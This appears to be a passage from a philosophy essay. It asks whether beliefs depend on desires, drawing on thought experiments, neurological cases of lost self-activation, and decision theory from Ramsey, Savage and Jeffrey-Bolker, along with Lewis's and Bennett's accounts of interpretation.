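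Milligan also argues that ordinary people have desires with no disposition to act on them. A man may want his friend's theory about a substance on a distant planet to be true, for the friend's sake, while knowing that he can do nothing to make it true. Perhaps he would act if he came to believe that some action would help, but Milligan thinks that counting this change of belief as a triggering condition stretches the idea too far. That judgement is debatable, since people's beliefs about what would help change all the time without changing what they are disposed to do. Still, the man is less disposed to act than someone who wants a cup of tea.

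Even if the Watchers are possible, belief and desire remain closely connected in them. The approach of rain pleases one Watcher and displeases another, depending on which weather each wants. Belief and desire jointly produce both action and feeling in people, but only feeling in the Watchers. So a philosopher who accepted that the Watchers are possible could drop the premise about action and still argue that a belief's role is to work alongside desires.

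### The same case without desire

Testing the dependence claim itself requires Watchers without desires as well. These indifferent Watchers see the clouds, remember last year's storms, expect rain by evening and feel surprise if it stays dry, but no weather pleases or disappoints them and they have no wish to know what comes next. On the view that taking part in reasoning is enough for belief, they believe that it will rain. Schwitzgebel's account would probably make them borderline believers. On Dretske's account, they have no beliefs if no desire ever shaped what they learned.

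Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent among all things. He looks peacefully across a valley and believes that the mountain on the far side is Everest and not K2, but his indifference means he won't bet on it. They argue that if such a monk is conceivable, degrees of belief cannot depend conceptually on preferences. Some philosophers reply that the monk would surely prefer an end to suffering to a kick in the shins. Elliott thinks this reply is mistaken, since complete indifference involves no obvious contradiction.

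Elliott then argues that the monk example refutes less than Eriksson and Hájek suppose. Two monks, Zee and Zed, have different credences but are equally indifferent, so they have the same preferences. Preferences at a given time therefore don't always determine what someone believes. Elliott accepts this, but doubts that many philosophers ever thought otherwise. Frank Ramsey, whom critics often take to have defined belief by betting, called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it". On Elliott's reading, Ramsey took beliefs to be among the causes of preferences, which allows for a belief that isn't currently producing any. Lewis's theory of interpretation would also allow the monk to have beliefs, because it favors assignments of belief that make sense of a person's evidence, and the monk's evidence includes Everest in front of him.

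Because these replies rely on the looser reading of "guiding action", they need to explain why an encyclopedia doesn't also have beliefs. Part of the explanation is that the monk already has a body, plans he could follow and beliefs ready for use, so a single new desire, such as wanting to win a bet, would lead him to act on his beliefs. An encyclopedia would need nearly everything that makes something an agent. The indifferent Watchers fall in between, because they can reason but would need both desires and limbs. Strawson's restriction doesn't settle the matter, since it is unclear whether a new desire would make the monk an agent or only change an existing one. If he already counts as an agent, the argument supports only the conclusion that a believer must be able to use its beliefs if it comes to want something, which is weaker than the dependence claim.

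### Patients who stop acting on their own

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson's creatures without dispositions to act might include actual people with neurological injuries. The most relevant condition is what the French neurologist Dominique Laplane called loss of psychic self-activation, also known as auto-activation deficit or athymhormia. Patients may stay in one place all day without speaking or starting anything, but they regain some activity for a time when someone prompts them. The damage is often to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that form circuits with the frontal cortex. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* reports that in most cases with basal ganglia damage, the damage affects the inner part of the pallidum on both sides.

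People can stop speaking and moving without being paralysed. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* describes a patient who became mute and motionless after strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of the brain, but without the movement problems that usually follow damage there.

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whom the researchers followed for three years. His circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose, and he spent 15 days in a coma. Scans showed damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, mainly in the upper part of the putamen and pallidum, but most of the ventral striatum, a lower region important for motivation, was intact. Blood flow to the prefrontal cortex was also low. When he woke, LD did not talk or start any activity unless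 someone prompted him. When asked, he described complete mental emptiness. He said he had no feelings but might have some in an exceptionally intense situation, and the doctors could not provoke any.

He nevertheless seemed to have beliefs. He never complained of his own accord, but he acknowledged that he was ill and had trouble with his voice, language and memory. His speech was very quiet, and he could raise his voice for a while on request. His test results were poor overall, though some were close to normal:

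| Test | Typical score | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about patterns (Raven's matrices) | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Words recalled without cues | 39 ± 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Words recalled with or without cues | 46 ± 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct card sorts without cues | 15 ± 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Card sorts with explicit cues | 23 ± 1 | 24 | 24 |

LD could recall far more words when the examiner gave him cues, so he had stored information that he did not bring to mind unaided. The cause was more likely his lasting difficulty with planning and controlling thought than a lack of desire. Between 15 and 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He began to choose films to watch, went shopping regularly and reported dreaming again, but his unaided recall did not improve at all.

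Riveros and colleagues also cite patients in whom the two problems occurred separately. One, with damage to the lower pallidum on both sides, had only the behavioural disorder. Another, with damage to the upper pallidum, had trouble planning and controlling thought but did not lose self-activation. So a severe loss of motivation can occur without a general loss of reasoning. This is some evidence against a version of the dependence claim that says beliefs vanish as soon as desires do.

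On one interpretation, patients like LD have beliefs without desires. LD reported emptiness, and *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* describes patients with flattened emotion, little capacity for pleasure and only brief reactions to emotional events. If desiring something is being disposed to take pleasure in it, such patients may have few or no desires. But LD also had a mild compulsion to count and check things, which suggests that he still had some motivation. His answers to doctors' questions, which are the evidence for his beliefs, may also be evidence of desire. Answering is an action, and if actions always come from desires, LD must have wanted something when he answered, perhaps only to oblige. Someone who thinks he wanted nothing has to treat his answers as more like reflexes, which makes them weaker evidence of belief.

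The other interpretation is that the desires are still there but no longer lead to action unaided. Everyone has some desires of this kind, since a sleeping parent still wants her children to do well. Richard Levy and Dubois's account of the syndrome favours this interpretation. They propose that patients can still process the emotional side of a situation but no longer connect rewards with behaviour, as summarised in *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*. People with adynamia, a broader lack of drive after brain injury, are easier to interpret. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, they often talk about their plans and goals and know what they want to do, but can't get started. LD is less clearly like them, because he reported emptiness and no plans.

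Behaviour alone may not show whether a patient has lost a desire or cannot act on it. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* reports that people with a form of frontotemporal dementia explored little, even in a room stocked with their favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. They may no longer have valued these things, or they may have valued them but been unable to turn that value into action, and the paper considers both explanations. What patients say can mislead too. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient who lacked self-activation and also confabulated, producing false memories without meaning to deceive.

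LD seems somewhat more likely to have had dormant desires than none, given his compulsions and his ability to respond to requests. It would help to know whether the films he chose after three years were the kind he had liked before the overdose, since that would suggest he had never quite lost his old tastes. But if a request merely gave him a new desire to comply, his answers still drew on beliefs he already had, so those beliefs had outlasted the desires that once led him to use them. The cases described here don't test whether someone who had never wanted anything could acquire beliefs, because all the patients had years of ordinary desires before the damage.

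### Haugeland on caring

John Haugeland required more than the dependence claim does, since one trivial desire would not be enough for him. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), he argued that computers do not understand what they process because they "don't give a damn". He pointed out that ordinary conversation and stories are full of matters such as guilt, folly and self-respect, and he thought that only a being that cares about who it is can care about these. Someone who had never minded what others thought of her might learn that people blush when they are embarrassed, but she would miss much of what makes a story embarrassing.

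This differs from Strawson's requirement of experience. The indifferent Watchers have experiences but care about nothing, so Strawson could count them as mental beings, while Haugeland would deny that they could understand a story. His argument is much more convincing for stories than for weather. A Watcher could tell rain from snow, predict either and correct its mistakes with nothing at stake. LD's average score for reasoning about patterns, when he had recovered little of his drive, also suggests that some kinds of thinking don't need much caring at the time. Haugeland could answer that LD had learned to think while he still cared, and that solving pattern puzzles is very different from understanding a conversation.

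Haugeland's view is also about understanding, which may require more than belief does. A child can believe that her parents are ashamed of something without understanding what shame is like. If Haugeland is right about shame, though, fully understanding some subjects requires particular desires, such as a desire for other people's respect. This links belief and desire more strongly than the dependence claim does, but only for particular subjects, and it gives no reason to think that the keeper would need to want more to know more about Peru.

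## Whether rich beliefs need rich desires: the argument from action

Suppose the dependence claim is true, so that the lighthouse keeper has no beliefs unless she wants something. It does not follow that she has to want more in order to believe more. A further argument tries to show that she does:

1. Two sets of beliefs differ only if they could lead the agent to act differently.
2. They could do that only if something the agent wants turns on the difference.
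3. So an agent's beliefs draw only those distinctions that matter to something it wants.
4. So its beliefs can be no richer than its desires.

Suppose two keepers want only a lit lamp. One has read that Peru's capital is Lima, and the other has read that it is Cusco. They order the same oil and trim the wick at the same times, so the first two premises imply that they do not differ in what they believe about Peru.

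The first premise has some support from Frank Ramsey. He thought that people often have hardly any feeling about the things they are surest of, and suggested that firmer and weaker beliefs differ in "how far we should act on these beliefs" (quoted in Bradley 2004, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*). Representationalists would reject the premise as an account of what belief is, but they might accept an evidential version, on which an observer has grounds for telling two sets of beliefs apart only if the sets could lead to different actions.

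The second premise is false if "could" covers changes in what the agent wants, such as a new wish to see Peru's capital. As with the dependence claim, the argument has to hold the agent's desires fixed and vary only the agent's situation.

### Eight possible worlds

A gardener is unsure whether the night will stay mild, whether the evening ferry will run, and whether her sister has tomorrow off. Each could go either way, which makes eight possible worlds. Her credences in the eight must add up to 1, so seven can vary freely and the eighth follows from them.

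Suppose she cares only about how many tomatoes she picks. Covering the plants would save nine tomatoes if there is a frost, but would cost her one if the night is mild, because covered plants grow more slowly. She should cover them if her credence in frost is above 1/10. In general, if covering saves *x* tomatoes in a frost and costs *y* on a mild night, she should cover them when her credence in frost is above *y*/(*x* + *y*). A single choice shows only which side of the threshold her credence is on. An observer who watched her choose at many different stakes could estimate her credence more and more precisely. But that credence is only one of the seven numbers, and her beliefs about the ferry or her sister would make no difference to how she treats the tomatoes.

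If she also wants to send a parcel on the ferry, walking to the harbour is worthwhile only if the ferry runs. If she wants a phone call that her sister can make only on a day off, staying in for it is worthwhile only if her sister is free. With these two added desires, her choices determine three credences, one for each fact. They determine nothing more if the values of the tomatoes, the parcel and the call add up, because the expected total then depends only on her credence in each fact separately.

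Many different sets of credences agree on those three numbers. Here are three:

- *Independent*: she thinks the facts have nothing to do with one another and gives each world a credence of 1/8.
- *Linked*: she is certain that the ferry will run if and only if her sister has the day off, perhaps because both depend on whether tomorrow is a holiday. The weather is independent of both.
- *Odd*: she is certain that either exactly one of the three things will happen or all three will. This would be a strange thing to believe, but it is consistent.

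| Her credence that... | Independent | Linked | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| the night stays mild | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the ferry runs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| her sister is free | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the ferry runs and her sister is free | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three happen | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

An observer can tell these apart only if the gardener wants something that depends on a combination of facts. Her sister will visit only if she is free and the ferry runs. If the gardener would gain twice as much from lunch together as she would lose from a wasted lunch, she should cook when her credence in a visit is above 1/3. She therefore cooks if her credences are Linked, but not if they are Independent or Odd. She benefits from buying cheese for a tomato salad only if her sister comes and the uncovered tomatoes survive the night. If the gain is five times the possible loss, she should buy it when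 her credence that her sister is free, the ferry runs and the tomatoes survive is above 1/6, as it is on Odd but not on Independent.

There are three single facts, three pairs and one triple, which makes seven numbers. If her wants depended on each of these in a way that her choices could show, all seven would be fixed, and her other credences about these facts would follow. For example, her credence that the ferry will run and her sister will be free but the night will be frosty is her credence in the pair minus her credence in all three. The gap grows quickly with the number of facts. With ten facts there are 1,023 independent numbers, but ten wants that each depend on one fact fix only ten of them.

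The example favours the argument so far, but it assumes that the gardener has to act before she learns anything. Suppose she still cares only about tomatoes, but can see whether the ferry leaves before she decides whether to cover them. She thinks that the wind that stops ferries also keeps frost away. Her choices at various stakes show that her credence in a mild night is 0.5 before she looks, 0.4 if she sees the ferry leave and 0.8 if it stays in harbour. If she updates as probability theory requires, 0.5 is an average of 0.4 and 0.8, weighted by her prior credence that the ferry would leave. That credence must therefore be 3/4, so her choices about tomatoes fix it even though she doesn't care about the ferry. If she could also learn about her sister's day off, her choices could fix all seven numbers in this way, provided that the ferry and the day off each still affected her credence in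 frost once she knew about the other.

### One prize and many bets

In a stronger counterexample, the gardener wants only a medal and no longer cares about tomatoes, parcels or her sister. Other people can offer her the medal on any condition they like, so the example doesn't depend on one fact being evidence for another.

In 1926, Ramsey described a way to measure the beliefs of such an agent. In Bradley's reconstruction, the method starts with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself, which Ramsey called "ethically neutral". Bradley's example is that there is a dust storm on Mars. Suppose the gardener is indifferent between an offer of the medal if there is a storm and an offer of the medal if there isn't. Since she wants the medal and has no interest in Martian weather, her credence in the storm must be 1/2. If it were higher, she would prefer the first offer.

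The storm can then be used to measure value. An even chance of two things has a value halfway between theirs, so if having the medal is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0, getting it only if there is a storm is worth 1/2. An even chance of that offer or nothing is worth 1/4, and further halving gives as fine a scale as needed. Someone with many interests might find actual goods with these intermediate values. The gardener has only chances of the medal, but these are enough in Bradley's version, which allows the prizes of a bet to be other bets.

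The last step is to find where a bet on any other proposition falls on the scale. The formula that Elliott applies to a dollar bet then gives her credence, using values from the scale and replacing the dollar with the medal. If getting the medal on condition that the ferry runs is worth 3/4 to her, her credence that it will run is 3/4. Seven bets, each on a different one of the eight worlds, are enough to fix all seven of her credences.

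This works only if the gardener can bet on any combination. Ramsey assumed that, for every value, each proposition is true in some worlds with that value and false in others. Bradley argues that this is inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework and replaces it with a weaker assumption. Nobody can offer the gardener the medal on condition that she never gets it, but this affects only her beliefs about the medal. She can still bet on the frost, the ferry and her sister.

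Having so few desires makes her beliefs easier to measure. A proposition is ethically neutral if two worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally good, and for her every proposition about the weather, the ferry and her sister is ethically neutral. If she longed to see her sister, a world with a ferry would already be better for her than one without, and an observer would have to allow for this when interpreting her bets. Gaifman and Liu (2017) point out in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that Ramsey saw similar trouble with ordinary bets for money. An extra pound may matter less to someone who already has plenty, and some people enjoy or dislike gambling for its own sake.

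Leonard Savage reached a similar result in 1954 by a different method. His theory has a set of states, which are ways the world might be, and a set of consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state. With eight states and two consequences, medal or no medal, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible acts. Savage then defined likelihood by preference, so that the agent considers one event at least as likely as another if she likes getting the medal in the first event at least as much as getting it in the second.

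Those comparisons alone would distinguish the three sets of credences in the table. If the gardener's credences are Independent, she is indifferent about which of the eight worlds she bets on. If they are Linked or Odd, she is indifferent among four worlds and sees no point in betting on the rest, but the four are different for Linked and Odd. Less regular credences can't be identified from these comparisons alone. For example, she would rather bet on a mild night than on frost whether her credence in a mild night is 0.6 or 0.7, so that preference doesn't show which credence she has. For this reason Savage required that states can always be divided more finely, which means there must be infinitely many of them.

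An observer can use coin tosses to measure an agent's credence that a night will be mild. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, and if the agent doesn't mind which sequence she bets on, her credence in each is 1/1,024. The observer can then find how many sequences a bet must cover before she likes it as much as a bet on a mild night. If it must cover 614, her credence in a mild night is about 0.6. More tosses would give a more exact figure.

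Gaifman and Liu note that two outcomes the agent values differently are enough to define all the probabilities in this way. In *Savage for dummies and experts*, Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) single out the two-outcome case of a more general version of the theorem, which also yields a unique probability function. They contrast Savage's approach, which assumes a rich set of states, with the one most economists now use, which assumes a rich set of outcomes instead. Both approaches therefore require fine distinctions, but Savage's requires them in the agent's beliefs about the world rather than in the agent's desires.

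Her beliefs contain seven free numbers, but with only two outcomes, her desires contain none. Williams explains that adding the same amount to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the agent's choices. An observer who knows only that she prefers having the medal to not having it can therefore set the medal at 1 and its absence at 0.

This example shows where the argument from action goes wrong. The second premise can be true of the gardener, since every distinction her beliefs draw affects whether she gets something she wants. But she wants the same thing in each case. The fourth step therefore does not follow from the third, because beliefs can far outnumber desires even when every belief matters to some desire.

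### What Savage assumes about desire

Savage's theory does put some requirements on desire, including that the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. A single preference is enough to meet this requirement, but the Zen monk, who likes every bet equally, does not meet it. The requirement resembles the dependence claim, at least as a claim about what choices can show.

Another axiom concerns agents who want several things. If the gardener would rather bet on the ferry than on the frost when the prize is a medal, she must have the same preference when the prize is a cake, provided she wants cake. Abdellaoui and Wakker call this the independence of beliefs from tastes. If an agent satisfies this axiom, her bets for a second prize add no information about how she ranks events by likelihood. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that richer beliefs need richer desires.

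More controversially, Savage assumed that a prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose the prize is a bowl of hot soup, which the gardener values twice as much on a frosty night as on a mild one, and her credence in frost is 1/3. A bet that pays soup if the night is frosty has an expected value of 1/3 × 2, and a bet that pays soup if it is mild has an expected value of 2/3 × 1, so she is indifferent between them. An observer who assumed that soup is always worth the same would wrongly conclude that her credence in frost is 1/2.

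Her choices between these bets can't show whether the assumption holds. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* makes the related point that a theorem may supply a unique probability function without guaranteeing that it measures the agent's confidence. Choosing between rival interpretations that fit the same choices is a further problem. The counterexample needs only an agent for whom the assumption is true. An agent that wants a medal for its own sake, equally in every world, is a good candidate. People with many interests are worse candidates because their wants affect one another. For example, a dislike of cold affects how much someone values soup.

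Savage's proof also assumes that for every consequence there is a constant act, one that produces that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu object that such an act can be impossible. For someone who has booked a flight, "arrived by plane" may be a consequence, but no act can produce it in a state where the flight is cancelled. They prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as each act has only finitely many possible consequences. For the gardener, the two are having the medal whatever happens and going without it whatever happens, and neither is hard to imagine.

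The gardener is still supposed to rank all 256 bets. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post that criticises Savage's framework, objects to the demand that agents rank every function from states to outcomes, including ones they think impossible. The number of bets is also a problem, since ten facts and one prize would give 2¹⁰²⁴ of them, far more than anyone has considered. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists think that rational preferences need not be complete, so long as the agent could extend them coherently. Most philosophers also treat preferences as judgements that explain choices, rather than as the choices themselves. If so, nobody has to offer the gardener all the bets, as long as she has, or could coherently form, a view about each.

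### Jeffrey and Bolker

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids these artificial bets. Samet and Schmeidler observe that his model has no consequences and therefore no acts. Instead, the agent ranks propositions by how much she would like each to be true. The desirability of a proposition is the average value of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by her credences in them.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out when such a ranking corresponds to credences and desirabilities, and how far it determines them, as Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, sets out. Unlike in Savage's theory, more than one probability function usually fits. Suppose the gardener now wants only a mild night. Her credence in one is 1/2, and she gives a mild night a value of 1 and a frosty one a value of −1, so that her prospects as a whole have a value of 0.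 Another assignment ranks every proposition in exactly the same order:

| | Credence in a mild night | Value of a mild night | Value of a frosty night |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Second assignment | 3/4 | 2/3 | −2 |

We get the second assignment from the first by multiplying the credence in each proposition by 1 + *c* × (its desirability) and dividing its desirability by the same factor. Here *c* is 1/2, but any value between −1 and 1 would preserve the ranking. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that preferences can therefore leave open which of two propositions the agent thinks likelier. In the gardener's case, mildness and frost are equally likely on the first assignment, but mildness is three times as likely as frost on the second.

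The method fails if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any *c* other than 0 would then make the factor negative for some proposition, and a credence can't be negative. So *c* must be 0, which leaves only the original credences. In this theory, then, preferences fix a unique probability function only if desirability is unbounded in both directions.

Jeffrey and Bolker require desires without limit, not complex desires, so their result does not rescue the proportionality condition, even though it shows that a modest desire is not enough. Someone with fifty separate interests, each limited in how well or badly it could go, is in the same position as the gardener. A miser who cares only about money, and for whom gains and losses matter without limit, could have unique credences. His desires are rich if richness means fineness of grain, but they concern a single subject, and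 "more is better" describes them completely.

Limited desires also leave only a small range of alternatives open. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes these alternatives as related by fractional linear transformations, the kind of rescaling used above. Once the scale of value is set, the probability functions that fit differ only in *c*, provided that propositions can always be divided more finely. A reply below *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions another way to settle the matter: adding the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely. Her beliefs then supply the missing information without requiring further desires.

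### The choice between final and derived desires

A supporter of the proportionality condition might say that the gardener who wants only a medal does have rich desires. If she has bet on the ferry running, she wants it to run. If she thinks the ferry is more likely to run than her sister is to be free, she would rather have a bet on the ferry running than on her sister being free. These desires are derived, and across all possible bets they are as fine-grained as her credences.

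But these desires are rich only because her beliefs are. Like the lighthouse keeper's derived desires, they would grow with her beliefs, however many an observer added. If derived desires count, the condition therefore holds almost trivially.

If only final desires count, the proportionality condition sets the wrong limit on ascribing beliefs. Suppose an agent has one final desire and seven credences. An observer who knows her preferences among bets can work out all seven. It would be strange to say that the observer isn't justified in ascribing these credences just because the agent has too few final desires.

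A compromise would have to count some derived desires and leave out others. Counting only those an agent would have whatever she believed would ensure that the desires counted couldn't grow merely because her beliefs did. But it would also leave out every derived desire, since each depends partly on beliefs.

### Situations with something at stake

Perhaps the bets substitute for rich desires. If the medal never in fact depends on the ferry, the gardener may never show what she thinks about ferries. This suggests a middle reading of the condition, on which the agent must have something at stake in a rich range of situations. One final desire could then support many beliefs if its satisfaction depended on many things, as a chess program's win depends on the position of every piece.

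The reading isn't clear unless it specifies which situations count. The situations the agent is currently in are too few. In the book chapter *Belief*, Brian Weatherson (2024) imagines himself relaxing by a stream, carefree and with few questions on his mind. He believes that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, but taking either 1415 or 1416 for granted would leave his answers to those questions unchanged. His present interests therefore can't explain why he believes the battle took place in 1415 rather than 1416.

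Weatherson once proposed that a person believes something if taking it for granted would change none of her answers to the questions that interest her, and her credence in it is above 1/2. This handles the 1416 case, but it fails for the proposition that the next roll of a die will be 4 or lower. By the stream, the roll doesn't affect his answers to any question that interests him, and his credence is 2/3, yet he only thinks this outcome fairly likely and doesn't believe it will happen.

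Weatherson now holds that a person believes something only if they are disposed to take it as given in at least one possible decision, which need not be one they currently face. His example is Sully, a Boston Red Sox fan who can choose between two free bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win the World Series this year, and the other pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully picks the second at once, because he takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004 and sees that the second bet can't do worse. His friend Mack makes the same choice, but first considers how likely it is that he has the year right. Since both men choose the same bet, the choice alone doesn't show whether someone takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004.

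The decision need not be likely or realistic. If the middle reading also allows unlikely decisions, the lighthouse keeper meets the condition even for her beliefs about Peru. Someone could offer to fill her oil tank if she names the capital, and she would say "Lima". Almost any belief could affect almost any desire in some possible situation, so the condition would then require little more than the dependence claim does.

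High stakes can also make a person lose a belief, according to Weatherson. He holds that a rational person stops believing something outright if it would be wrong to rely on it in answering a question that now interests her. He discusses a case from Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, in which Stella is offered a bet that wins her a penny if steel is stronger than Styrofoam and kills her if it isn't. She sensibly refuses. Ross and Schroeder think she still believes steel is stronger, since she has no new evidence about it. Weatherson replies that if she believed it, she would also believe she could win a penny without risking anything, and her refusal would make no sense. If he is right, a person can have fewer outright beliefs when more is at stake, though her credences may stay the same.

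The middle reading considers the situations that an agent normally meets, rather than only the present one or every possible one. Suppose two keepers have memorised the same encyclopedia and want only a lit lamp. One gets her oil without being asked anything, while the other buys from a supplier who sells only to people who can answer a geography question. On a constitutive version of the middle reading, only the second believes that Lima is the capital of Peru. This is hard to accept, because the first keeper would give the same answer if the supplier asked her, without having to learn anything first.

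An evidential version is more plausible. Someone who has watched the second keeper answer the supplier has evidence about her beliefs that nobody has about the first keeper's. But the two keepers want the same thing, so the difference in evidence comes from what has happened to them, not from how much they desire. An observer can also get such evidence without watching someone choose. If the observer knew that both keepers had memorised the encyclopedia, that would be some reason to ascribe the belief to both, without waiting for the supplier to call.

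## How far desires narrow down beliefs: the argument from interpretation

The gardener's bets reveal her credences only because the observer already knows she wants a medal. With a stranger, an observer has to work out beliefs and desires together. Supporters of the proportionality condition might hope that this case gives them a better argument. If the stranger's desires are trivial, almost any beliefs will fit what she does, so an observer seems to have no reason to ascribe one rich set of beliefs rather than another.

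### Lewis's Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gives his own version of Davidson's thought experiment. An interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and his whole physical history. From these facts alone, the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis uses the thought experiment to ask what makes it true that Karl has the beliefs and desires he has, not to propose a practical method.

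Lewis proposes six principles that a good interpretation should satisfy. Four of them mainly concern Karl's language. For example, the sentences Karl is disposed to utter should normally express things he believes. The other two apply to creatures without language as well:

- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, nothing else he could have done at that moment should have a higher expected value, given his credences and desires.
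- *Charity*: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, in the interpreter's opinion, with allowance for the life he has led.

### Two explanations of a call at poker

Rationalization alone would barely narrow down what Karl believes and desires. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why with an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and, judging by the cards, thinks she will win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, thinks she will lose.

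Suppose calling wins or loses $100, folding changes nothing, and *q* is Alice's credence that she has the better hand. If she wants the money, calling has an expected value of 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 1/2. If she wants Bob to have the money, the signs reverse and she should call when *q* is below 1/2. If she doesn't care who gets it, her call is compatible with any credence, like any choice by the Zen monk.

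This last case suggests an argument for the proportionality condition as a rule for interpreters:

1. An interpreter is justified in ascribing a belief only if it helps to explain what the agent does.
2. A belief helps to explain what an agent does only in combination with the agent's desires.
3. If those desires are trivial, almost any beliefs would explain the agent's behaviour equally well.
4. So beliefs much richer than the agent's desires explain nothing, and an interpreter is not justified in ascribing them.

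"Trivial" is ambiguous here. If it means that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, almost any beliefs fit, but the argument supports only something like the dependence claim. If it means that the agent's desires are simple, the third step is false. An interpreter who knew that Alice wanted only money could infer from her call that *q* was above 1/2, and other stakes would narrow *q* down further, as they did for the gardener.

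Alice's belief is hard to work out because she might want many different things. Each extra desire an interpreter is free to ascribe to her makes another set of beliefs fit her call. A richer set of desires can therefore make it harder to tell what someone believes.

### What Davidson and Bennett contribute

The argument combines ideas from two philosophers. Davidson emphasised that an interpreter has to ascribe attitudes together. His main concern was language, where an interpreter seems to face a circle, since she needs to know what a speaker believes to find out what his sentences mean, and vice versa. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, he thought that the interpreter could break the circle by holding either belief or meaning fixed. She assumes that the speaker is mostly right, and works out what his sentences would have to mean for this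 to be so.

Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) takes decision theory as a guide to how this could work, since choices also depend on two things, belief and desire. The comparison supports the argument's second premise, but it doesn't imply that belief and desire must be equally rich.

Davidson's treatment of language even counts against requiring beliefs and desires to be proportionate in complexity. Lewis sketches a method based on it, in which the interpreter first uses Karl's speech and the principle of charity to settle what he believes, and only then adjusts Karl's desires to explain the rest of his behaviour. On this method, the lighthouse keeper's readiness to say that Lima is the capital of Peru is good evidence that she believes it, however little she wants. Lewis objects that the method relies too heavily on speech and should let behaviour of all kinds constrain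 Karl's beliefs as well as his desires. He prefers to start with all of Karl's behaviour and all the evidence Karl has had, and to work out what his words mean afterwards.

The premise that a belief has to explain something comes from Bennett, whose book *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) treats belief and desire as part of a wider theory of goals. His *Cognitive ethology* summarises the starting point, which is that an animal may be built and placed so that doing a certain thing will soon get it a certain result. For example, a squirrel beside an oak may be able to reach safety by climbing. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) adds that an animal has safety as its goal when it is in a condition where it does whatever it thinks will make it safe. Citing this goal explains the climb by a generalisation that also covers the animal's other escapes.

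Without such generalisations, interpretation is too easy. An observer could say that the animal climbed the tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, or because it was hungry and thought the treetop was edible. An observer who invents a new belief and desire for every action can explain anything the animal has done, but can't predict what it will do next. Bennett suggests that the observer should connect the animal's beliefs systematically with what it can see, hear and smell, and should assume that its desires change only slowly or for a visible reason, such as a large meal.

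Neither remedy requires the animal to want many things, and an animal with one unchanging desire would be especially easy to interpret. The connection with the senses can also justify ascribing beliefs that the animal has no use for. Suppose an observer sees the lighthouse keeper read notices about oil deliveries and then arrange her week accordingly. This is evidence that she generally believes what she reads in sources she trusts. If she also trusts her encyclopedia, she probably believes its entry on Peru. The behaviour that serves her one desire is enough to test the generalisation, which also covers subjects unrelated to the lamp.

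### Economy of explanation

Bennett also holds that an observer shouldn't explain behaviour by a belief if something simpler would do. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever a certain chemical is in the water, the chemical is enough to explain the behaviour. But an animal might give the same alarm call in response to dozens of sights, sounds and smells that have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a predator. The best single explanation of all these calls is that the animal thinks there is a predator nearby.

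In this example the animal always does the same thing for the same purpose, and only what it senses varies. Bennett writes that he held a somewhat different view in 1976 and changed it after Christopher Peacocke criticized it. On the revised view, a belief can be worth ascribing because it unifies many kinds of evidence, even if it leads to only one kind of action. This is a reason to relate the richness of an animal's beliefs to the range of evidence it responds to, rather than to the range of things it wants.

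Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, came to think that the rule of economy had no deep justification. If two explanations predict different behaviour, an observer should test them. The rule then only advises expecting the simpler one to be correct, which is usually good advice because most minds on this planet are fairly simple. If two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, ordinary considerations of simplicity apply. In Bennett's example, an animal shows a grasp of one, two and three, but uses the number four only to compare groups of four with other groups. An observer needs a special reason to say that the animal has a general concept of four, because that also means supposing that something prevents it from using the concept in other ways.

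The keeper doesn't act on her belief about Lima because she has no interest in Peru, as the observer already knew. A supporter of proportionality might compare this belief to the animal's concept of four, since she never seems to use it, but her case needs no mysterious obstacle to explain why. The two explanations also predict different behaviour when the supplier asks the geography question.

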